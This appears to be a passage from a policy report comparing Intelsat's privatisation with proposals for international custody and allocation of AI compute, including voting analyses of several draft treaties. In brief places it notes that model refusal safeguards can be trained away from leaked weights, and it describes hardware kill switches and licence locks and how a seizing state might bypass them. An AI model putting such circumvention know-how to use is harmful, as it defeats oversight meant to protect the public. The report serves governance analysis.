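Inmarsat worked much like Intelsat, with investment and votes tied to use. By the 1990s it also served aircraft and land vehicles, and private companies such as Iridium were planning satellite telephone networks. Inmarsat's members decided it needed to raise money and take decisions faster than an organisation of governments could. In April 1999 they transferred the business to a British company, and the signatories received shares in proportion to their investments.

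Intelsat's managers had also concluded that slow decisions were a problem. In 1998 Intelsat moved some of its satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies, and in 1999 it announced that it would privatise the rest.

Congress passed the ORBIT Act in March 2000, after Inmarsat had become a company and Intelsat had decided to become one. The Act controlled how the two privatisations were completed, but it did not start them. The new companies had to give up their immunities, choose boards that were mostly independent of the old signatories, and sell shares to the public to dilute the signatories' ownership. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite services in the United States, could restrict a company that did not comply.

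The European Commission warned in August 2000 that the Act might conflict with American trade commitments, though no formal dispute followed. In *Shark Attack in Space*, Mechanick (2003) called the Act one of the strangest laws Congress had ever passed. Most of the companies and experts GAO interviewed thought trade agreements and the trend towards private telephone companies had done more than the Act to open foreign markets.

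### Who received Intelsat?

On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites, contracts and debts to Intelsat, Ltd., a company in Bermuda. The shares went to the signatories in proportion to their investments, so they followed past use of the system. GAO lists the largest holdings:

| Shareholder | Share in July 2001 (%) |
|---|---|
| COMSAT, by then part of the American defence company Lockheed Martin | 21.8 |
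| Videsh Sanchar Nigam (India) | 5.4 |
| France Telecom | 4.2 |
| Telenor (Norway) | 4.1 |
| British Telecom | 3.8 |
| All former signatories together | 86.1 |

Former signatories still held 76.6% of Intelsat in May 2004. Intelsat registered a public share offering that spring, then withdrew it after Congress had extended the deadline again. In January 2005, four private equity firms bought the company for about $3 billion and took on its debts. The smallest signatories had each held 0.05%, worth about $1.5 million at that price. In April, the FCC accepted that the sale had diluted the former signatories' ownership enough (SpaceNews, 2005).

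Inmarsat followed a similar path. Two private equity firms took control in 2003, and the company listed its shares in London in 2005. In June of that year, the FCC ruled on whether the company had met the Act's requirements.

### Service to poor countries

The intergovernmental organisation survived as ITSO, but without any satellites. In return for the satellites, the new company had signed a contract promising to keep a global network that could connect any country to any other, give everyone access without discrimination, and go on serving its "lifeline" customers, mostly in poor or remote countries that depended on its satellites.

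ITSO also watches over Intelsat's orbital positions and the radio frequencies that go with them, which it calls the common heritage of its members. The term does not have the legal meaning here that it has for the seabed. The United States and Britain registered the positions internationally and license them to the company. According to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), all the member states had let Intelsat's satellites take priority over their own national and regional systems.

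Members pay nothing towards ITSO, so it depends on money from the company it supervises. The contract guaranteed twelve years of funding. After that, the director general had to negotiate further payments with the company's chief executive. This worked until 2019, when Intelsat refused to pay and stopped handing over all the information it had agreed to provide. ITSO began arbitration, but in May 2020 Intelsat filed for bankruptcy protection with about $15 billion of debt, and the case stopped. For the next few years ITSO was funded by short-term settlements.

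Intelsat left bankruptcy in 2022, and SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, bought it on 17 July 2025. Warren Communications News (2025) reported that ITSO had told the FCC during the agency's review of the sale that Intelsat was not paying ITSO enough. The FCC approved the sale and confirmed that the public service contract still applied. But ITSO could not tell whether Intelsat had kept its promises, because the company supplied limited information that year.

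SES has since agreed to fund ITSO until the end of the 2028 financial year, and ITSO describes the relationship as much more cooperative. ITSO's May brochure lists 149 member states and three staff (ITSO, 2026). The organisation still has one potentially strong remedy. Since 2017, its treaty has allowed other companies to take over frequencies that Intelsat gives up, misuses or loses, provided they accept the same public duties. ITSO would probably need the cooperation of the United States or Britain to use this remedy, because they issue the licences.

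### Safety at sea

The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), the public body that remained after Inmarsat was privatised, has a narrower role. It checks that satellite companies provide the distress and safety communications that international maritime rules require large ships to be able to use. Inmarsat has changed owners several times since 1999, most recently when the American company Viasat bought it in 2023, and the safety duties passed to each new owner.

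IMSO also depends on money from the companies it oversees, but it has a stronger position than ITSO. A company can offer these services only if the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, recognises it, and shipowners have to buy equipment that works with a recognised system. Inmarsat therefore has a commercial reason to meet the standard. It also lost its monopoly on the service when the agency recognised Iridium in 2018, so ships no longer depend on one company's willingness to cooperate. A satellite company needs no comparable approval from ITSO to win customers.

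### A finished job or a lost asset?

Intelsat had done what its founders wanted by the time its members sold it. It had built a global network within five years and connected countries that AT&T would probably have ignored. By 2001 private satellites and cables could carry most of the traffic, so governments had little reason to own a telephone wholesaler together, and Intelsat was losing business because it made decisions slowly.

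Privatisation did not produce lasting competition among these companies. Intelsat bought PanAmSat, its first private rival, in 2006. SES bought New Skies, which Intelsat had split off, that same year and Intelsat itself in 2025, so it has now absorbed all three. During the FCC's review of the Intelsat purchase, the competing operator Eutelsat/OneWeb said that SES and Intelsat each carried just under half of satellite-distributed video in the United States. However, SES now faces other competition, including from Starlink's thousands of low-orbit satellites.

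The public lost mainly the orbital positions. Other countries had yielded the best ones to a shared system, and they would find it very hard to assemble such a set again. Private owners now profit from these positions. Some of the sale price reached the public through state-owned telephone companies, but poor countries got very little because shares were based on past use of the system.

ITSO's members gave up their share in the satellites' owner and were supposed to benefit from a promise of service instead, but ITSO could not properly check the contract. Its uncertainty in 2025 does not show that any country lost its connection, and many have gained access to cables or other satellites since 2001. Selling the satellites was probably sensible, but the members could have protected the contract better. The FCC already attaches ITSO-related conditions to Intelsat's licences for the shared orbital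 positions. A condition requiring full reports and a fixed annual payment would have made it much riskier for Intelsat to stop providing either.

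## How does frontier compute differ from fissile material as a thing to hold in custody?

People who want an international body for AI usually compare it to the nuclear agencies rather than to Intelsat. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, name Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have pointed to the IAEA as a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, calls for governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

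A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, a data center to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched product. A body that held chips would therefore hold production equipment, which puts it closer to the Atomic Development Authority than to the LEU Bank.

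| Property | Fissile material | Frontier compute | Effect on custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | At least six for each controlled nuclear item | One company at some steps | Easier |
| Owners | States, in the 1940s | Mostly five American companies | Harder |
| Civilian use | Mainly reactor fuel | Business and science of every kind | Harder |
| Detection | Radiation | Buildings and electricity demand | Easier for large sites, harder for loose chips |
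| Durability | Keeps its value for decades | Newer chips soon swamp it | Harder, though a hoard loses value too |
| Use from abroad | Impossible | Routine | Harder to know the user, easier to cut one off |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Cheap | Harder |

### Few makers, private owners

The best evidence for the analogy is the concentrated supply chain for advanced AI chips. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

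*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects this concentration to last, because the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Horowitz and Kahn call it temporary, since Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up and slightly older expertise is already spreading. Chinese companies were still well behind in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports on its page *AI chips* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But an international body would have to last much longer than a lead of a few years.

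A few chokepoints make it easier to control new chips as they leave the factory, but they do not give anyone custody of chips already sold, which have private owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, so a government in 1946 could have handed over its plants by treaty. To hand over AI chips today, a government would first have to buy them from companies or expropriate them.

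The owner of a data center is often not its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data center, and Anthropic as its user. An international body could replace the owner, the operator or the customer, and would gain a different power in each case.

If the body took over the existing data centers where they stand, the United States would host nearly three-quarters of the capacity. That also rules out anything like the strategic balance of 1946, at least at the start.

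Civilian use is a further obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading AI developers, so a body that took every chip would be running much of the world's ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues sensibly recommend leaving small-scale compute alone, but inspectors would then need a way to know what the exempt clusters are doing. They consider workload monitoring probably too intrusive for international use with current techniques. The consultants of 1946 wanted an international body to own uranium so that nobody would have to determine what it was for.

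### Gigawatts and suitcases

Radioactivity helps border guards find nuclear material and helps inspectors check what it is. Chips give off nothing comparable, but a large data center is very hard to hide. According to a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI, the largest one it knew of, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit of measurement), a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the electricity demand of all AI compute to that of New York state. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, which is surely right for one the size of New Carlisle.

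Individual chips have been much easier to lose. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The cases in its tables range from a college student with six chips to an alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers by employees of Supermicro, an American server maker.

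The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the allegations behind it have not reached a verdict, and Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling investigators detect. It assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

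Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that there is no evidence of diversion and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, contradicted him. The indictments in Epoch's tables also make Huang's position hard to defend. A body that took custody of the big data centers would start with a fairly complete inventory of those sites but would have poor records of compute elsewhere.

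### The same result from fewer chips

Developers keep finding training methods that reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running models falls by a factor of about 3 each year, excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

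A result that needs 10^26 operations today takes a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run in Epoch's mid-2026 summary. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the same result will need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in two years. If it falls by a factor of 6 a year, the result will need about 2.8 × 10^24.

| | Today | After two years, factor of 3 | After two years, factor of 6 |
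|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| H100s needed for a 90-day run | 32,000 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Power (megawatts) | 50 | 6 | 1.4 |

The last two rows assume that each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws as much power as the average at New Carlisle, including cooling. A 50-megawatt site is a major customer of any electricity grid, but a 1.4-megawatt site could pass for a factory or a university computer room. Even at today's requirement, the number of chips smuggled, by Epoch's median estimate, would be enough for twenty such clusters.

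Some estimates are far higher. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a trend to the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then averages the trends with subjective weights. At a factor of 60, nine chips could do the work of the 32,000 after two years. That figure deserves some scepticism, because such trends can rest on very few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a similar method as a check, fits a line to as few as three. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts a range of 3 to 60 and warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

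There is also evidence that small clusters benefit less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grew with scale: the switch from older networks to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A review described by Epoch AI found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, a body that held most of the chips could slow the discovery of new methods, but it could not stop anyone from using published ones.

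The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has fallen slowly. According to *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and later methods reduced the critical mass by a factor of two or three. AI developers may reduce the compute needed for a given capability by that much in a year. Inspectors can therefore use the same uranium threshold for decades, but they would have to keep lowering a limit on compute.

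Custody of compute is more useful for preserving a lead. A body with ten times as much compute as anyone else could probably stay ahead, because it could use better methods on its own chips too, but it could not prevent others from eventually reaching the level of capability that had worried its founders.

### A stock that shrinks by standing still

Unlike uranium in a warehouse, a stock of chips gives its holder less influence over time, even if every chip keeps working, because the rest of the world is buying so many new ones.

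Suppose a body holds 50 of the world's 100 units of compute and buys no more, while everyone else's stock doubles each year. The others have 100 units after one year and 200 after two, so the body's share falls from 50% to 33% and then to 20%.

The actual market has grown faster than that. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate and the body bought nothing more, it would have 50 units out of 625 after two years, or 8%. Physical wear hardly matters by comparison, because Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

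To keep its half, the body would have to buy half of all new chips. In May 2026, Epoch put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and half of that is about $500 billion. The backers of the LEU Bank raised $150 million to cover about twenty years. The AI industry spends that much in 80 minutes. At New Carlisle's average cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $150 million would buy the equivalent of 3,000 H100s.

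The comparison is a little unfair, because the LEU Bank was only meant for emergencies, while a body meant to control AI would need a large share of the market. But no international organisation has ever had a budget this large, and member states would have to renew it every year. Even a generous single founding contribution would give the body only a few years of influence.

The same growth weakens anyone trying to cheat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* emphasises that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. A government that secretly hoarded chips before leaving the system would start in a strong position but quickly fall behind unless it could get new ones. Rapid growth therefore favours controlling chip factories much more than controlling a stockpile of chips.

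### Customers on another continent

A chip can be used remotely through an account and a network connection, whereas a power company needs the fuel inside its reactor. American controls restrict the shipment of chips to China, but Chinese customers may generally rent chips located elsewhere, subject to sanctions checks and limits on use, according to Epoch's smuggling report. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Its main point is that nobody seems to know the figure, because the cloud companies do not publish it. Even the lower number slightly exceeds Epoch's median estimate for smuggling.

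Guards at a data center cannot tell who is using it. A body with custody would also need to control the accounts, check customers' identities and look for people renting on someone else's behalf. These powers are a form of allocation authority, which the body could exercise without owning the building.

Remote use does have advantages for a custodian. The IAEA has to send uranium from Kazakhstan by rail through Russia or China, whereas a body with a data center could serve a landlocked country by cable. It could also cut off a customer who broke the rules, while the IAEA cannot remotely disable fuel it has already delivered.

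Computing cannot be stored, so it is more dangerous for a customer to depend on a supplier for computing than for nuclear fuel. European operators of Russian-designed reactors hold more than three reloads of fuel on average, so they would have years to find another supplier. If the body, the host state or a cable operator cut off a country's computing, the work that relied on it would stop the same day, and a promise of replacement supply would have to take effect within hours to be of much use.

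### Confiscating the chips but not the model

A trained model with a trillion internal numbers, or weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Two servers, each with eight H100s, have enough memory to run it. If inspectors confiscated the tens of thousands of chips that trained the model, anyone with a copy could still use it.

Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to model weights. Bomb designs are also easy to copy, but a person with a blueprint still needs fissile material, whereas a person with the weights does not need the chips used to train the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it implausible that AI companies could protect unpublished weights from a rival superpower's spies, and aims only to keep them from terrorists and insiders.

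Much of this spread happens without theft, because some developers publish their models. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. If an international body took several years to negotiate, many of the capabilities it was supposed to contain would already be free to download.

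Custody of chips is still useful because every copy of a model needs chips to run on. If one copy occupies 16 chips, 100,000 copies need 1.6 million. A body with most of the world's compute could keep a stolen model from running at that scale and could prevent its owner from training a much larger successor. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that nuclear-style institutions may suit AI that poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Training the largest models meets the last two conditions, but a small group running one copy of a finished model does not.

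### Is there a denaturant for compute?

Denatured uranium was supposed to let states have reactor fuel that they could not quickly turn into bombs. An equivalent chip would do ordinary work well, be nearly useless for training dangerous models, and be very hard to convert to that use.

Nvidia has already sold chips, the H800 and H20, that it deliberately weakened to fall below American export thresholds. Epoch AI says they made up most of the roughly one million Nvidia processors that legally reached China in 2024. Weakening chips is a poor substitute for denaturing fissile material, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, whereas no amount of 4% enriched uranium will make a bomb unless someone enriches it further.

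Limits on networking come closer. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a few chips can run one. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that each chip could connect only to an approved list of others. A chip that could link to only 15 others would still serve many customers, but it would be awkward to use in a cluster of 30,000. As algorithms improved, however, smaller clusters would become dangerous, and the limit would have to fall until it interfered with ordinary work. Engineers are also learning to train models over slower connections.

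It is also unclear where to set such a limit. Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance.

Safeguards inside the model are weaker still. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away. A government may need only one good engineer to do this, and that engineer can then send the instructions to everyone else.

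### Seizing a data center

The planners of 1946 counted on a state needing a year or more after seizing a plant to build a militarily useful number of bombs. There would be no such delay with a data center, because the host state could use machines that served customers one day to train a model the next. No government appears to have seized a large AI data center, so the delays below are rough guesses based on how such sites work.

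| State of the site | Delay before the host can use it |
|---|---|
| The staff cooperate and the software works | Hours or days |
| The owner has erased the software and locked the accounts | Weeks, if the host has good engineers |
| The chips need regular licences from abroad | None until the licences run out, then as long as it takes to break the locks |

At the rate assumed earlier, a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations a day. It could complete a 10^26-operation run in just over four days, probably before other governments had agreed on a response. The host would also get any weights stored there, unless the owner had encrypted them and kept the keys elsewhere.

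Hardware locks could restore some of the delay. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scheme in which a chip periodically proves to an outside authority that nobody has tampered with it, and receives a cryptographic signature that lets it keep working. If the signature does not arrive, the chip disables itself. According to the paper, firmware updates could add this to existing chips, because models such as the H100 already have related security features.

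The paper also proposes that chips verify their location by measuring how long signals take to reach known landmarks. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot send it faster than light. This would help against smuggling but not against the seizure of a data center, because the chips would not have moved.

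The value of a licence lock depends on how long each licence lasts. If the host seized the New Carlisle-sized site with 30 days left on the licence, it could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations before the chips stopped, compared with 2.4 × 10^25 if one day were left. But with daily licences, a technical fault or cyberattack at the authority could shut down every data center that depended on it.

A state would also have time, laboratories and physical possession of the chips, which would make it much harder to defend against than a smuggler. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that these mechanisms would not be perfectly secure and presents them as a supplement to export controls. The mechanisms could at least spread quickly, because at recent growth rates chips sold in the last two years make up about 84% of the total stock. If every new chip had a lock, most of the world's compute would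 have one within two years.

Compute seized by the host government would also lose value faster than seized uranium. If chip makers refused to supply the site, its share of world compute would fall by about five-sixths in two years. That might deter a government that wanted a lasting computing industry, but it would matter much less to one that wanted a single training run, because that government could keep the resulting weights after the chips were obsolete.

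Locks would move part of the custody from the host state to whoever issued the licences. An outside authority could disable the chips without sending guards, though it could not get them back. It could also disable the chips of a host that had broken no rule, so a government asked to accept a data center of locked chips would want to know who controlled the licences.

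## Which powers over compute would an international body hold under current proposals?

Most of the main proposals for an international AI body would leave advanced chips with companies and give the body a say in who may train the most capable models. None would have the body own the world's advanced chips, whereas the planners of 1946 wanted an authority to own the world's uranium.

In 2025 Forethought suggested that a group of governments could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together on the model of Intelsat, but left membership and voting shares for later work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, specifies both and adds a draft treaty for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.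 He expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them to give others something definite to criticise.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a single secure laboratory as the only place allowed to train advanced models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would bring chips into monitored sites. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies share chips and the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it safely.

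| Proposal | Title | Custody | Allocation authority | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Project owns its models; no rule for data centers | Contractors and host states (inferred) | Project approves the largest training runs | United States; others jointly on major decisions (inferred) |
| MAGIC | Consortium owns its laboratory (inferred) | Consortium | Consortium alone trains advanced models; members control chip exports | No rule |
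| MIRI draft treaty | Present owners | Owners, under inspection | Technical body approves chip transfers and mid-sized training runs | United States and China, one each |
| Chips for Peace | Present owners (inferred) | Present owners (inferred) | Member states, through export controls | No rule |

Entries marked "inferred" follow from the rest of the proposal. The others are the proposers' own.

### Owners and guards

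Under the MIRI draft, large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Each country would have 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, but it might affect a university. The university could have to move its chips into the custody of a larger data center and use them remotely, though it would still own them.

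Scher and colleagues do not think this is too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. But a cloud customer can switch to another company, whereas the university would need the treaty's technical body to approve any move of its chips. Scher and colleagues also say the American government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. For a site like New Carlisle, that could mean paying for $35 billion of buildings and equipment.

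MAGIC would guard its own laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it in Singapore, which is stable and has strong relations with both the United States and China. Judging by the nuclear precedents, the consortium would still depend on Singapore's government not to seize the site. A single laboratory would also concentrate everything in one place, whereas the 1946 plan called for spreading facilities out to maintain a strategic balance. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but they warn that this would make security and control harder.

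MacAskill worries about seizure by the United States, which would host half of his project's compute. His plan therefore gives the leaders of the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centers. If technically feasible, it also splits the encrypted model weights among these countries, so that nobody can unlock them unless two-thirds of the countries agree.

The encryption would protect stored copies of a model better than running ones, since a model normally has to be decrypted to run. American engineers would also have physical access to half the chips and might find a way to bypass the switches. Forethought does not say whether one leader could use the switches without the others' consent. If so, New Zealand could shut down the whole project despite holding very few votes.

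### Permission to train

All four plans restrict training, but at very different levels. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, and the MIRI draft sets the same one, which would stop every leading developer at once. MacAskill's draft treaty requires permission only above 10^27 operations, roughly twice the largest training run in Epoch's mid-2026 summary, so it would apply to the next generation of models. At the rate assumed earlier, a data center the size of New Carlisle would reach the lower limit in about an hour and the higher one in about six weeks.

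The MIRI draft also covers smaller training runs, from 10^22 to 10^24 operations. The developer would have to give the technical body its training code and supervised access to its data, and inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. A Brazilian company training a mid-sized translation model would therefore need permission from two foreign governments, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work.

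The technical body would also have to authorise every sale or transfer of AI chips. It would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales or transfers of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. The United States and China could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips.

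Under the MAGIC plan, governments would order cloud companies to refuse large training runs. The plan says this would need no new monitoring inside each country, because cloud companies already track the size of these runs. This is less reassuring in Google's case, because Google owns data centers and trains its own models, so it would be policing itself. MAGIC could also run a "compute bank" that gave outsiders remote access to its chips. This would resemble a fuel bank, except that MAGIC could cut off a user's access at any time.

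O'Keefe gives the central body much less power. It would publish safety standards and carry out inspections, while each government regulated its own companies. Members would coordinate their export controls and could expel a country that broke the rules, cutting it off from advanced chips and models. He thinks an international regulator that governments would trust to run their AI industries directly "seems out of reach" for now.

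### Who wins with 52% of the votes?

Intelsat for AGI proposes tying votes to equity. The United States would hold 52%. The eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in "good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained models above the limit without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes.

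Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. The table assumes that other countries buy the whole 23% and that countries in good standing can vote.

| Group | Votes (%) | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | Can pass or block | Can block |
| All nine founders | 67 | Can pass or block | Can pass or block |
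| United States and the buyers | 75 | Can pass or block | Can pass or block |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | Powerless | Can block |
| Other founders and the buyers | 38 | Powerless | Can block |
| Buyers and countries in good standing | 33 | Powerless | Powerless |

The founders' combined votes would exceed the threshold for a major decision by only a third of a percentage point. If one founder objected, the United States would probably need votes from the buyers or from countries in good standing.

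The result could change if companies buy the shares. If they bought all 23%, only the other 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5% of those votes. If the two-thirds threshold applies to votes, the United States could then pass major decisions alone, including amendments to the treaty. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. If the threshold applies to all the equity, the United States would still need support from other founders. MacAskill does not say which he means.

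As a safeguard, his main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, six must agree, so any four could block it. The draft treaty in his appendix omits this rule. Without it, if China bought the whole 23%, it and the United States could outvote all of America's allies on a major decision. Under Intelsat's 1964 voting margin, by contrast, the United States always needed another member's support for a major decision.

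The draft treaty's list of major decisions also does not include permitting training runs outside the project or changing the 10^27 limit. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could let its own companies train outside the project and refuse everyone else, and nobody could block those decisions.

MacAskill intends these terms to be temporary. Governments would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever came first. The Europeans accepted similar terms in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought had already noted that the American lead in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. The allies could then have to renegotiate from a weaker position.

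### Two vetoes in the MIRI draft

An Executive Council would govern the MIRI treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could tighten the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

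Scher and colleagues defend this because it reflects who leads in AI and keeps the treaty easy to change. It would also protect the two countries most able to break the treaty. The draft mentions remote switches that would let the Council disable chips if it could not verify what they were doing. Since the Council acts by consensus, it could not use these switches on American or Chinese chips without the consent of the country concerned. The Council would also approve inspections at short notice. On the wording of that article alone, a superpower suspected of a breach could block an inspection of itself.

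Baruch insisted in 1946 that no veto should protect a violator. The MIRI proposal relies instead on each superpower to watch the other with its own satellites and spies, and to respond itself if necessary. Other members would have less protection. Either superpower could veto a chip sale between two of them, and the superpowers together could change the rules for everyone.

*Taking control* (2023), which builds on the MAGIC plan, does not say in its summary of the laboratory who would be in charge. It claims that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but this claim has little support because the original MAGIC paper contains no voting rule.

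### American export licences

The US government already has wide authority over the allocation of advanced chips that it neither owns nor guards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence and whether to grant it. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by the autumn of 2026 exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed licences to supply the chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, wherever those companies operated.

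A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends licensing to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and tightens it for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities there, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American-headquartered recipients in the first five countries are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

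The rule also now requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will rent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from the embargoed countries. The MIRI draft counts an H100 as 15,824 of these units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips could finish a 10^24-operation training run in about 38 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough compute to exceed the MIRI and MAGIC limits without the supplier needing a licence under this requirement.

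Suppliers have to ask data center operators about the operators' customers. If an operator will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries who train models for a Chinese company. The Bureau will consider licence applications case by case, which gives it more discretion than the IAEA's director has at the LEU Bank.

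In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences worldwide, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The new rule formally cancels the Biden rule. It is an interim rule, open to public comment for 60 days, although the headline of Combs (2026), *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, makes it sound permanent. Existing data centres have 90 days to adjust.

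Friendly countries can also lose access. Chip factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer has American approval or authorisation. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify for authorisation, so those without approval face immediate disruption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended treating Israel, India and Poland better and using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". The American government is not bound by any rule like the IAEA's limit on political conditions.

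### Could buyers trust a body that needs these licences?

An international body can allocate only the chips it can get. Members of Intelsat for AGI would have the "ability to purchase frontier chips", but the draft treaty does not oblige the United States to issue the licences they would need. The American representative's vote, which any ordinary decision would need, would not guarantee those licences. At Tarapur, the President wanted to send the fuel and still had to overcome an independent regulator and a vote in Congress.

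The United States could promise licences in advance, as Russia did for the Angarsk reserve. This would make routine purchases more predictable, though Congress could still change the terms by law, as it did in 1978. A cautious buyer would therefore want chips installed in its own country. These would protect it only for a while, because a two-year interruption in supply would leave it far behind countries that were still buying.

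The MIRI draft requires the technical body's approval for a chip sale but does not abolish national licences, so a buyer might need both, and either refusal would stop the sale. O'Keefe relies openly on export controls but wants procedures, which he does not specify, to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. A modest start would be to require a member that refuses a licence to justify its decision to the other members within a fixed time.

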